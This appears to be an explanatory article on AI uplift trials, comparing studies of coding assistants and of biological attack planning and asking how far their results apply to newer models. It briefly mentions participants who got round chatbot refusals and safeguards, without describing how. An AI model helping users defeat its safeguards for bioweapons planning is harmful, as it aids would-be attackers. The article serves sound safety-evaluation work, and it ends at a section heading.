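# AI uplift in coding and in other domains: how far results from older models apply to newer ones

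## What an uplift study measures

In AI safety and policy, uplift is how much access to an AI model changes a person's performance on a task. The models are mostly large language models, such as those behind Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, and the tasks range from repairing software to growing cells in a laboratory. To measure uplift, researchers usually give a model to some people, withhold it from others, set everyone the same task and compare the results.

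Companies and governments use the results of uplift studies when they decide how to release or regulate AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes several developers that added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. But trials with people are slow, so a result often concerns a model that its developer has since replaced. How far such a result applies to the newest models depends first on what the researchers measured.

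The word "uplift" suggests an improvement, but there may be none. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 16 people who have experience of running uplift studies, calls "human uplift study" a misnomer for this reason. Bengio and colleagues cite a trial in which AI slowed experienced programmers by 19 per cent on complex coding tasks. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) prefers the neutral term "treatment effect". It also notes that OpenAI rarely uses "uplift" and, when it does, has meant the improvement from one model version to the next. In the usual sense, uplift is a model's effect on the performance of the person using it, and it can be positive, zero or negative.

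### Why biology, hacking and coding

Biology and offensive cybersecurity matter to catastrophic risk because people who want to do great harm but lack the skill could misuse models to do it. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) gives two reasons for focusing on biology. A virus can spread far beyond its first target, and cheaper DNA synthesis, standard reagent kits and easily available equipment have lowered the material barriers, so know-how is now a larger share of the remaining difficulty. Some experts cited by Bengio and colleagues dispute the second reason. They think most novices would still be stopped by the difficulty of acquiring equipment, obtaining regulated materials and carrying out complex procedures. Better advice from a model is dangerous only to the extent that a lack of advice was holding the attacker back.

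The argument is similar for cybersecurity, where there are fewer physical obstacles. Sellers on underground markets already offer ready-made AI tools to people who could not have written them.

Coding is on the list because faster programming, though harmless in itself, could speed up AI development. AI companies employ many programmers, and their work includes building the next model. If today's model speeds up that work, the next one will be finished sooner and may speed it up further. Bengio and colleagues raise the possibility of decades of progress within years, which would leave very little time to test safeguards or write laws. The people of interest in coding are therefore often experts, whereas the biology studies mostly concern beginners, and a model could easily help one group and do little for the other.

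### The comparison that nobody can observe

For a single person, uplift is the difference between what she achieves with the model and what she would have achieved at the same moment without it. Nobody can observe both the actual result and this second one, called the counterfactual. If she does the task twice, she has had practice by the second attempt, and if two people do it, one may be better at it.

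Random assignment gets around this for groups. Chance decides who receives the model, so skill, motivation and other factors that affect the outcome tend to even out between the groups, including factors the researchers never thought to record. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the standard guidance on reporting medical trials, adds that randomisation lets researchers use probability theory to work out how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one they saw. A comparison between volunteers who chose to use AI and colleagues who did not has neither benefit. Early adopters are often more skilled already, so the effect of their skill gets counted as an effect of the model.

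Randomisation works best in large groups, because chance can leave small ones badly matched. For trials of fewer than about 200 people, Hopewell and colleagues therefore suggest restricting it, for instance by randomising beginners and experienced participants separately. Uplift studies can be this small. The 16 that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants.

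*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty et al., 2026) reports a study at Amazon that used two kinds of comparison. Non-experts drafted plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, which specialists then graded. Some participants had only a search engine, and others had the model from the start. Comparing these groups gives the model's effect on planning from scratch. Another group planned without the model on one day and revised the plan with it the next, which gives its effect on improving an existing plan. This before-and-after comparison is weaker because a second day of work would probably improve a plan anyway, and no group revised its plans without the model.

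The control arm is the group that works without AI, and uplift is measured relative to the tools that group may use. Usually these are the ordinary internet, since the question is what a model adds to tools that anyone can already reach. This baseline has become hard to keep constant. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, notes that search engines now have AI built in and that participants in the control arm can open a commercial chatbot after hours. In a drug trial, by contrast, patients in the control group probably cannot get the drug, as one of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees pointed out. AI use in the control arm generally shrinks the measured effect. A control arm with up-to-date search may still be the right one if the question is what a new model adds to the tools people now have, but then uplift can stay flat from year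 to year while everyone's absolute ability, including that of attackers, rises.

Access is also different from use. Trials commonly compare everyone who was offered the model with everyone who was not, so the average effect includes people who ignored the model or used it badly. If half the people offered the model never open it, the average effect roughly halves. This average is the right figure for predicting the effect of releasing a product, but it is a poor guide to what a determined user could achieve with the model.

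### Why "no significant effect" is not "no effect"

In a hypothetical trial with 100 people in each arm, two succeed without AI and four succeed with it. The success rate is twice as high with AI, but the difference is only two people, who might have succeeded anyway.

A confidence interval measures that doubt by giving the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data. By the usual formula, the 95 per cent interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from about 0.4 to 11. This range includes 1, which would mean no effect, so the result is not statistically significant. A summary could correctly report "no significant uplift", but "no uplift" would be wrong because the same data are compatible with a tenfold rise in the success rate.

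Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, explains why it is a mistake to read a non-significant result as evidence of no effect. A significance test assumes there is no effect and measures how surprising the data would be if that were true. Unsurprising data cannot confirm the assumption, because the test started from it. Halsey reports that around half of scientific papers make this mistake, and he recommends deciding beforehand on the smallest effect that would matter, then checking whether the interval excludes it.

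Whether the invented trial passes that check depends on the threshold. The interval for the simple difference runs from roughly 3 percentage points worse to 7 points better. This is somewhat reassuring if only gains of 10 points or more matter, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the success rate tripled.

A study can also miss an effect because its tasks are too easy or too hard. In 2024 Anthropic ran a laboratory pilot with eight people and fairly basic procedures. The pilot found no uplift, but participants with only the internet did surprisingly well on every task, which left the model little room to help. The company did not treat the result as strong evidence either way. The opposite problem, a floor effect, arises when a task is so hard that nearly everyone fails with or without AI. Tasks modelled on weapons development run this risk because the work they imitate is hard.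 For laboratory work, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends taking several measurements at key points along a procedure rather than a single one at the end. This can show that people got further with the model even if nobody finished.

### Tests without human participants

Much of the evidence about what AI can do comes from sources other than uplift studies, such as benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or problems that researchers give to the model alone. In one example from Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. That result does not measure whether a beginner in a laboratory, using the model, would notice that something has gone wrong, describe it properly, recognise a bad answer and carry out a good one by hand.

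Autonomous evaluations go further than question-and-answer tests. The model receives a goal and some tools, for example a computer terminal and a network to break into, and works without human help. One well-known measure is the length of software task that AI agents complete with 80 per cent reliability. People are involved only in defining that length, which is the time a human professional would need for the task. Bengio and colleagues estimate that it doubles about every seven months.

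Such tests imply quite a lot about uplift for work done entirely on a computer. If a model can finish a job alone, a person with no relevant skill can have it done by asking, provided the model does not refuse. This inference fails for laboratory work, because a person still has to carry out the physical steps. Failure is harder to interpret in either setting, because a model that cannot complete a task by itself may still help a person past the one step where she was stuck.

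Researchers have an incentive to use tests without human participants because these cost less. They can run a benchmark on a new model the day it comes out, whereas repeating an uplift trial means recruiting new participants. As a result, the evidence about the newest models tends to come from tests without people.

### One result, several numbers

Suppose a much larger trial finds the same success rates as the invented one, 2 per cent without AI and 4 per cent with it. The risk ratio, which is the second rate divided by the first, is 2, and the gain is 2 percentage points. It would be true to say that AI doubles the chance of success, and also true to say that 96 per cent of people fail even with AI. The table, also with invented figures, shows how loosely the risk ratio and the gain are related.

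| Success without AI | Success with AI | Risk ratio | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 2 | 2 |
| 40% | 80% | 2 | 40 |
| 40% | 42% | 1.05 | 2 |
| 0% | 2% | undefined | 2 |

According to *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, a guideline from medicine, ratios tend to be more stable than percentage-point differences when the starting level of risk differs, so they carry over better to other populations. The same guideline warns that a ratio on its own can make an effect look too large when the outcome is rare. Success at a dangerous task usually is rare. Percentage points come closer to showing how many more people would succeed. If 1,000 people try, a rise from 2 to 4 per cent means 20 more successes. Medical guidance therefore calls for reporting both, but *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios* cites reviews in which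 only 8 to 20 per cent of trials did so.

Coding studies often measure how long a task takes. If a job takes 10 hours without AI and 8 hours with it, the time ratio is 0.8. Some writers report this as 20 per cent less time, others as 25 per cent more work per hour. A time ratio makes most sense when nearly everyone finishes, because if most people fail, there are few finishing times to compare.

A "4 times" from a biology study and a "20 per cent" from a coding study can describe the same effect, so the two figures alone don't show that AI helps biologists far more. Suppose a job takes people 10 hours on average, with a bell-shaped spread (a standard deviation of 2 hours), and a model cuts everyone's time by a fifth. One researcher times all the participants to the end and reports a time ratio of 0.8. Another stops the clock at 7 hours and finds that about 7 per cent have finished without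 the model and 27 per cent with it, a risk ratio of 4. A third allows 20 hours, sees practically everyone finish in both groups and reports a risk ratio of 1.

Nobody can rank "4 times" in one study against "20 per cent" in another without knowing the task, the time limit and how well people did without AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* includes a template that requires these details. A finding should name the population and task, the kind of AI access, the size of the effect with its confidence interval, the outcome, the comparison condition and the period of the study. Two results that differ on most of these points measure different things.

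### Three dates

Every uplift study has three dates: when the model was released, when the data were collected and when the result was published. These can be far apart, and readers mostly see the publication date, which is the least informative. Gupta and colleagues point out that an early trial by RAND, an American research organisation, was published in 2024 but tested models "as of summer 2023".

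The date when a study collected its data determines nearly all its conditions apart from the generation of AI tested, which depends on the model's release date. These conditions include how practised the participants were with chatbots, what the control arm could find online, and which safety filters were in place. Hopewell and colleagues ask medical researchers to report their recruitment dates for much the same reason, since the routine care around a trial keeps changing.

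The model itself may change while a study runs. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees, who was working on a cybersecurity study, noticed that a model refused many more requests after an update, and the team no longer had access to the earlier version. A three-month study can therefore end up averaging results from two rather different versions of a model under the same name.

Participants' skill with the tools changes as well. An interviewee at an AI company thought that a complete novice might show little uplift at first and considerably more after six months of learning to use the tools. A safety team deciding whether to release a model would like to know how well people will use it after several years of practice, but a trial measures how well they use it in the week of the experiment. An old result can therefore be out of date even for the model the researchers tested.

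## Trials of models released before 2025: coding and biological attack planning

In the best-known trials of models released before 2025, AI saved programmers a good deal of time but made no statistically significant difference to people planning biological attacks. Besides domain, the trials differed in who took part, what the researchers measured, how many people they recruited and how willing the model was to help, and any of these differences could account for much of the gap.

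### Coding with Copilot

The main early coding trials tested GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests how a line or function might continue as a developer types in a code editor. The developer can accept, edit or ignore each suggestion. Copilot originally ran on Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code.

In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues tested Copilot in May and June 2022, just before its general release. They hired 95 professional programmers through Upwork, a freelancing site, and asked them to write a toy web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible. They randomly assigned Copilot to 45 of them. The other 50 could use anything else, including web search. A server counted as finished when it passed twelve automatic tests, and the pay fell from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours.

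Among those who finished, the average time was 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 minutes without it, a time ratio of 0.44. Peng and colleagues call this "55.8% faster", meaning 55.8 per cent less time, which is equivalent to 126 per cent more work per hour. The estimate of time saved is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 21 to 89 per cent. The success rate was 7 percentage points higher with Copilot, with an interval from 11 points lower to 25 points higher.

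This is good evidence that Copilot sped up this job but much weaker evidence about programming in general, because the job was short and self-contained and nobody assessed the quality of the code. Three of the four authors worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft.

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analyses three trials that were closer to ordinary work. Companies gave Copilot to a random subset of their developers, or to some teams earlier than others, and all the developers carried on with their usual work. The main outcome was the number of pull requests each developer completed per week. A pull request is a bundle of code changes submitted for review, so it is roughly one unit of finished work. The intervals in the table are calculated from the published standard errors.

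| Company | Period of the trial | Developers | Change in weekly pull requests | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Sept 2022 – Apr 2023 | 1,746 | +27% | +2% to +53% |
| Accenture | Jul – Dec 2023 | 320 | +18% | −19% to +55% |
| Unnamed electronics manufacturer | Sept – Oct 2023 | 3,054 | +54% | −30% to +138% |
| All three combined | | 4,867 | +26% | +6% to +46% |

The combined total is smaller than the sum of the rows partly because Cui and colleagues removed Microsoft staff who were not software developers.

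The intervals were wide despite the thousands of participants, because developers' output varied a lot from week to week and many of them ignored the offer of Copilot. At Microsoft, only 8.5 per cent of those offered it signed up in the first two weeks. Reminders in February 2023 raised the share to 42.5 per cent, but the company opened Copilot to the control group soon afterwards.

The percentages in the table are therefore estimates of the effect of using Copilot, not of being offered it. In outline, the method is to divide the difference in output between the two groups by the difference in take-up. If an offer raised average output by 10 per cent, and take-up was 40 percentage points higher among those who received it, the estimated gain per user would be 25 per cent. This assumes that the offer did not affect the output of people who ignored it. The estimate also applies only to developers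 who used Copilot because of the offer, and they may not be typical. Dividing by a small difference in take-up also magnifies any noise in the data.

A second trial at Accenture was abandoned when layoffs hit 42 per cent of the participants. Its very rough estimate was a 39 per cent fall in pull requests, and including it lowers the combined gain to 21 per cent, with an interval from about 2 to 41 per cent. Copilot may also have reduced code quality. In the completed Accenture trial, the share of compile attempts that succeeded fell by 17 per cent, although Cui and colleagues found no sign of worse code at Microsoft. Copilot probably helped developers finish more work, but the size of the gain is very uncertain from these trials.

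In all these trials, a person still did the job. Cui and colleagues describe the Copilot of 2022 and 2023 as "an intelligent autocompletion tool". Chatbots could also answer questions about code, but developers could not rely on either to complete a whole task. Even in early 2024, Anthropic's largest model, Claude 3 Opus, failed at least three of the five multi-step computing tasks that Anthropic gave it to complete alone with tools. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card* attributes most of the failures to a lack of persistence and creativity, invented facts, simple mistakes and an inability to debug errors.

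### Planning a biological attack

Early work on biology showed that chatbots could produce worrying information, but not that they helped people do more than they could without them. Gupta and colleagues mention a classroom exercise in which chatbots gave non-scientists information with both peaceful and harmful uses. The exercise had no control group, so it didn't show how much the students would have found with a search engine.

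*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a RAND study, added the missing comparison between planning an attack with and without a chatbot. Researchers played attackers and wrote plans for one of four fictional scenarios. The main comparison involved twelve teams of three, each with seven weeks and up to 80 hours of work per person. In every scenario, one team had only the internet, while two others also had one of two unnamed chatbots.

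Eight specialists scored each plan from 1 to 9 for biological feasibility and for operational feasibility. The overall score was the square root of the two scores multiplied together, because an attack needs both parts to work. A plan scoring 5 and 1 therefore gets 2.2, while a plan scoring 3 and 3 gets 3.

Teams with only the internet averaged 3.52, and teams with a chatbot did 0.22 points worse, at 3.30. If the chatbots had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64 per cent of the time (p = 0.64). The specialists did not rate any plan from either group as satisfactory.

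*Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (OpenAI, 2024) tested individuals on shorter tasks. The participants were 50 biology experts with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group could use the internet, and the other half could use the internet and GPT-4. Everyone answered five research questions, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, in a supervised session of up to five hours. Graders who did not know which participants had used the model scored the answers.

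Mean accuracy on a 10-point scale was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 among experts and 0.25 points higher among students. Completeness was 0.82 and 0.41 points higher, respectively, though OpenAI suspected that this was partly due to how much text a model writes. OpenAI found no evidence that GPT-4 saved time. None of the differences was statistically significant by the test it chose, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift".

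A third company, Meta, reported a similar exercise later that year in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Pairs of people with little or moderate training spent six hours planning a fictional biological or chemical attack. The pairs with Llama 3 could also use web search and a library of scientific papers through the model. Meta found no significant uplift.

### Why the biology results were not significant

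Twelve teams is a very small sample. Based on RAND's published figures, the 95 per cent interval for the effect of a chatbot runs from roughly 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better. Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that they could have detected only a change of about 1 point, and estimate that detecting a change of 0.22 points would take a sample ten times larger. That estimate looks optimistic, because ten times as many teams would shrink the margin of error only about threefold, to around 0.3 points.

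Differences in team membership added a lot of noise to the scores. RAND ran three extra teams, all with a chatbot. Two had little experience of either biology or chatbots and scored 2.12 and 1.25. The third, whose members were skilled at getting round chatbots' safeguards, scored 5.24, the highest of all fifteen teams. However, its plan had a lighter review than the others, and judging by its chat logs, it probably owed its score mostly to careful reading of published research. Mouton and colleagues concluded that who was on a team mattered more than whether it had a chatbot. The results from the extra teams cannot show whether the chatbots helped beginners, because no team of beginners worked without one.

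Refusals also limited how much the chatbots helped the RAND teams. One chatbot declined so many detailed questions that most of its users went back to searching the web. The other answered more readily, but its useful answers came in small pieces that users had to check. The study therefore tested the chatbots as they were available to the public in the summer of 2023, with safeguards on. It doesn't show how much the same models would have helped if they had answered freely.

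OpenAI avoided this problem for its experts by giving them a version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly. The students used the standard version and spent some of their time trying to get round its refusals. So the experts' larger gain could come from their knowledge, their version of the model, or both. A comparison in the *Claude 3 Model Card* suggests that safeguards matter. People using Claude 3 without safeguards answered harmful biological questions slightly more accurately, and in less time, than people with only internet search. Anthropic found no change in accuracy or time for people using it with safeguards. The comparison is only suggestive because Anthropic gives no sample size or effect size.

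The dispute over OpenAI's trial is about a statistical correction. The company compared people with and without GPT-4 on several measures for each of five tasks, separately for experts and students. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, about one in twenty comparisons will look significant by chance even if the model has no effect. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the threshold by the number of comparisons, so with ten comparisons a result needs a p-value below 0.005 instead of 0.05. None of OpenAI's differences passed the corrected threshold, but according to a footnote, the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if tested by itself without the correction.

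Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that OpenAI should not have used the correction. In his view, it is meant for researchers who test many unrelated hypotheses and report whichever one works, whereas this trial tested one obvious hypothesis, that the model makes people more accurate. He also noted that the experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, and compared this with five coin flips all landing tails, which has a 1 in 32 chance.

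Marcus is right that the main question needed only one test, but the coin comparison overstates the evidence. The same 50 experts did all five tasks, so if chance had put slightly stronger people in the GPT-4 group, that group would have tended to do better on every task. Marcus also points out that 4 of 25 experts with GPT-4 succeeded on one task, compared with 1 of 25 without it. The risk ratio is 4, but its 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.5 to 33.

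GPT-4 probably helped the experts somewhat, but groups of 25 were too small to measure precisely how much. OpenAI said that access to the unrestricted model "may increase" experts' ability to find such information. It also warned that in tests for danger, a missed effect can be much more harmful than a false alarm. That warning is hard to reconcile with using a correction that reduces false alarms by making missed effects more likely.

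### Coders and attackers compared

Mouton and colleagues thought the contrast with other kinds of work could be real. They cite research in which AI improved the quality of management consultants' work by more than 40 per cent on tasks within the model's abilities. On a task beyond those abilities, consultants with AI were 19 per cent less likely to reach the right answer. By this account, planning a biological attack was too hard for the models of 2023. Another possible reason, according to OpenAI, is that dangerous biological information was easier to find online than its staff had expected, so a model had less to add.

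Both explanations are plausible, but neither gives much reason to expect the contrast to last. If the tasks were too hard for 2023 models, better models should narrow the gap. Good free information is also available for coding, since Peng and colleagues' control group could look up answers on Stack Overflow, a large question-and-answer site for programmers.

The trials also measured different outcomes. Peng and colleagues timed a job that most people could finish, and paid more for speed. RAND fixed the time available and had specialists grade the result, so a chatbot that only saved its users time would not necessarily have raised the score. OpenAI recorded time, but Walsh (2024), writing about the two biology trials in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, notes that the company paid its experts by the hour, which gave them little reason to hurry. He also criticises its scoring because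 someone who missed an early step got no credit for later ones. A participant whom the model had helped with most of a task could therefore score about as badly as one who got nothing right.

Small samples also limited what these trials could detect. Judging by its p-value, the time saving in Peng and colleagues' experiment was about 0.8 standard deviations, which is large relative to the variation between programmers. Scores for the plans in RAND's study had a standard deviation of about 0.9 points, so an equally large effect there would have been about 0.7 points, less than the study could reliably detect. Small coding trials had the same difficulty. Accenture's trial had 320 developers, more than twice as many people as the RAND and OpenAI studies combined, and its result was still not significant. Cui and colleagues also cite a 2022 laboratory experiment that found no significant difference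 in how long programmers took.

The participants' skill also mattered, but its effect is harder to sort out. Professional programmers can usually tell whether a suggestion makes sense, and those in Peng and colleagues' experiment could also check by running the tests. RAND's planners had no tests to run and had to look up anything they doubted. Within coding, the less experienced developers seemed to gain more in both sets of trials. In OpenAI's trial the experts gained more, but they also had the more cooperative model. AI can also slow experienced developers down, as it did in the early-2025 coding trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

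The coders also had better access to their model. Copilot worked inside their usual software, and writing a web server gave no grounds for refusal. OpenAI's participants used GPT-4 without browsing or data-analysis tools, though the company thought these tools could have made it noticeably more useful. The models' general ability does not explain the difference in results, because GPT-4 was newer and more capable than the Codex model behind the 2022 Copilot result.

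OpenAI's experts were the biology participants most like the programmers, since they knew the field and had a model that would answer their questions. They also had the largest gain in either the RAND or the OpenAI trial. This fits the idea that AI helps people who can use its answers, provided that the model does not refuse to give them, though one small trial cannot establish that. The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI helps with code but not with biology.

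None of the biology trials tested whether participants could make anything in a laboratory, which is why Walsh thought RAND and OpenAI had both overstated their conclusions. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* (Ho and Berg, 2025) points out that text-based trials leave out the practical skill people gain from laboratory work. A large improvement in planning might therefore only slightly increase what an attacker could do.

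### What the researchers said about later models

Mouton and colleagues concluded that attack planning was beyond the models of summer 2023, but said they had not measured how far beyond. The task might be just out of reach, so that the next models would manage it, or so complex that language models would never help much. They said it was an open question how long their finding would hold. They also noted that they had not tested models without safeguards, and that future versions of such models might be more capable and less restricted.

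OpenAI thought future systems might provide "sizable benefits to malicious actors", and presented its trial as an early version of a test to repeat on those systems. Marcus argued more bluntly that even if GPT-4 could not get a malicious expert over the threshold, nobody could infer from that whether GPT-5 would.

The coding researchers were cautious too. Peng and colleagues warned mainly about applying their result to other tasks and programming languages. Cui and colleagues, whose June 2025 paper covers Copilot as it was in 2022 and 2023, wrote that coding assistants were changing rapidly even while the team was working on the article.

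The biology results soon became outdated. In 2025, RAND itself published Brent and McKelvey's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, which argues from examples that models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. Trial evidence followed by early 2026, at least for work on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with newer models clearly outperformed novices who had only the internet.

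## METR's two trials of experienced software developers

In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which AI slowed experienced developers down. It began a second trial that August with newer tools, and ten of the original developers took part again. Together, the two trials are the closest thing in coding to a direct test of whether an old result still holds for newer models. The estimates moved from a slowdown to a probable speed-up, but the later figures are hard to trust because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

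### The early-2025 trial

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 regular contributors to large open-source projects for *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. On average, the projects were about ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on them for five years. METR paid the developers $150 an hour for work they wanted to do anyway.

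Each developer listed real jobs from the project, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and split up the longer ones so that most would take two hours or less. They predicted how long each job would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided, job by job, whether they could use AI.

On tasks where AI was allowed, the developers could use any AI tool or none. Most used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet with Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent that can search files, edit them and run commands. On the other tasks, they could use search engines but not generative AI, including autocomplete. They recorded their screens and reported how long they worked, including time spent on changes after another developer reviewed the code.

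This design avoids a weakness of the Copilot trials at Microsoft and Accenture, which counted pull requests. A developer can complete more pull requests just by splitting the same work into smaller pieces, but METR's developers defined their tasks before they knew whether they could use AI. Each developer also worked both with and without AI, so differences in skill between developers could not be mistaken for an effect of AI.

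The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2 to 39 per cent. The estimate comes from fitting this equation to the data:

log(time) = a + b × AI + d × log(forecast time without AI) + error

Here "AI" is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, and the forecast is a proxy for task difficulty. The time ratio is e to the power b, so a b of about 0.17 gives a ratio of 1.19, a slowdown of 19 per cent. A simple comparison of average times, which doesn't allow for difficulty, gives a slowdown of 34 per cent, because the AI group happened to get slightly harder tasks.

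It is not certain that AI slowed these developers down. The lower end of the interval is close to zero, and the interval became somewhat wider when Becker and colleagues also allowed for chance in who took part. But they got similar results when they analysed the data in several other ways, and they estimate that AI slowed down three quarters of the developers.

### Felt speed and measured speed

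Before starting, the developers expected AI to reduce their times by 24 per cent. After finishing, they believed it had reduced them by 20 per cent. So for a job that takes 100 minutes without AI, they predicted 76 minutes with it and later believed it had taken about 80, while the measured average was 119. Outside experts were further off, with 34 economists predicting an average saving of 39 per cent and 54 machine-learning specialists predicting 38 per cent.

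Working with AI for weeks did little to correct the developers' impression, probably because nobody does the same task both with and without AI. The tasks also varied widely, and the average developer completed only about 15. A rough calculation from the width of METR's interval suggests that a developer who compared eight tasks done one way with seven done the other could misjudge AI's effect by a factor of almost two in either direction. A developer could not have noticed a 19 per cent slowdown against that much variation.

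AI may also have made the work more pleasant. Some developers reported that working with AI took less effort, though one noticed no difference. After the study, 69 per cent of the developers kept using Cursor.

The developers' forecasts ranked tasks reasonably well by how much AI would help, but were too optimistic across the board. The slowdown was smaller on tasks where they expected AI to save more time, and it disappeared where they expected to save at least a third of the time. Their optimism is a reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much faster AI makes them. Their ability to tell where AI would help also matters for the second trial, where developers' expectations affected which tasks METR could observe.

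### Why AI slowed these developers down

Becker and colleagues searched the recordings, interviews and subsets of the data for evidence of 21 possible causes, and found some evidence for five. They call this evidence speculative because the trial was too small to compare subgroups reliably.

One cause of the slowdown was unreliable output. Developers accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions in Cursor, and 56 per cent of them said they often had to make major changes to AI-written code. When they could use AI, they spent about 9 per cent of their time checking and cleaning up its output and another 4 per cent waiting for it. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then threw the code away and solved it by hand.

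The models also lacked knowledge that the developers had never written down. One developer knew a particular line had to stay because of an unusual case involving older data, but found this hard to convey to the model.

The developers' expertise limited how much AI could help. The slowdown was larger on familiar kinds of task, and developers found AI most useful for things they had never done. One who was new to Git hooks, scripts that run automatically at certain points in a programmer's work, thought AI had saved him three hours. The projects' size and complexity probably added to the slowdown, since developers reported that AI made more mistakes in large codebases.

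The remaining cause, overconfidence in AI, helps explain how merely allowing developers to use it could slow them down. Developers who realised that AI was wasting their time could have stopped using it, which would have brought the effect close to zero, but those who believed it was saving them time had no reason to stop.

Better models could turn the slowdown into a speed-up even for the same developers on the same projects. Even a developer who knows her code well loses little time on a model that usually gets the job right on the first attempt. Becker and colleagues expected that more reliable, faster or better-prompted AI could speed up developers in this setting. They also had preliminary evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working alone, could often write the core of a solution for these projects, though its work typically lacked documentation, important tests or the required code style.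 If the models were that close to producing acceptable work, a modest improvement could save developers much more time.

### Objections to the first trial

Many critics blamed the slowdown on inexperience with Cursor, which only 44 per cent of the developers had used before. METR gave each developer a half-hour introductory call with basic training, and some advice later. Becker and colleagues reply that developers who already knew Cursor slowed down about as much as the others. They also found little difference when they left out each developer's first eight AI tasks, and saw no clear improvement over the first 50 hours of use.

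That makes it unlikely that beginners' mistakes caused the slowdown, but it is weak evidence about people with hundreds of hours of practice. At first, only one developer appeared to have more than 50 hours' experience, and he worked about 25 per cent faster with AI. After the paper appeared online, another said he had misreported his experience and had over 100 hours. AI had slowed him down, and adding his tasks brings the estimated speedup for the most experienced group to roughly zero, though two people are too few to show whether more practice helps.

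Recht (2025) objected in *Are developers finally out of a job* that one task can affect the next. The developers chose the order of their tasks, and they can get tired after several in a row or get faster with a new tool as they keep using it. These effects break the usual statistical assumption that the result of one task does not depend on whether AI was available for another.

This is a fair criticism of the result's precision. Tiredness would bias the estimate only if it affected tasks done with AI more or less than tasks done without it, for example because developers saved their AI tasks for the end of the day. Becker and colleagues heard no reports of this but could not rule it out. Learning could also bias the estimate. A developer who used AI to understand part of the code during one task might do the next one faster without it, and the trial would then understate how much AI helped.

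METR paid developers by the hour, which gave them little reason to hurry, as in OpenAI's biology trial. It decided against bonuses for completed tasks because they might encourage developers to split up tasks or lower their standards. Hourly pay applied to tasks with and without AI, so it would explain the slowdown only if it made developers dawdle more when they had AI. That is conceivable, because the recordings show somewhat more idle time on tasks with AI.

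Inaccurate time reports are a less likely explanation for the slowdown, because on tasks with usable recordings it was 25 per cent by the length of the recording and 24 per cent by the developers' own reports. Developers may have done more work on each task with AI, since they wrote 47 per cent more code relative to the task's forecast length. But this difference was not statistically significant, and longer code is not necessarily better. Developers who said that AI had led them to expand their tasks also slowed down less than the others, and we would expect the opposite if extra work caused the slowdown.

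Becker and colleagues also considered whether heavy AI users had stayed away from the study because they would have to work without AI half the time. Nobody raised this concern during recruitment, but one participant said afterwards that he was unlikely to join another such study for that reason.

### The repeat with late-2025 tools

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports on METR's second trial. As in the first, developers specified their tasks in advance, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. By then many open-source developers had started using agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can carry out longer pieces of work with less supervision.

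METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers. Ten had been in the first trial, and the other 47 came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. The table shows how AI changed the time per task. A minus sign means that AI saved time.

| Group | Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
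| Second trial, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new recruits | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Neither group in the second trial had a statistically significant time saving. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous blogger, estimates a saving of 6 per cent for the whole sample. An average of METR's two estimates, weighted by precision, gives the same figure, with an interval from about 16 per cent less time to 5 per cent more.

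The new recruits saved less time than the returning developers, but the gap is only about one standard error. It could easily be due to chance, so it is not good evidence against METR's explanation of the first trial. The result is still surprising, because if large, mature projects contributed to the original slowdown, people working on smaller and newer ones should have gained more.

### When developers refuse to work without AI

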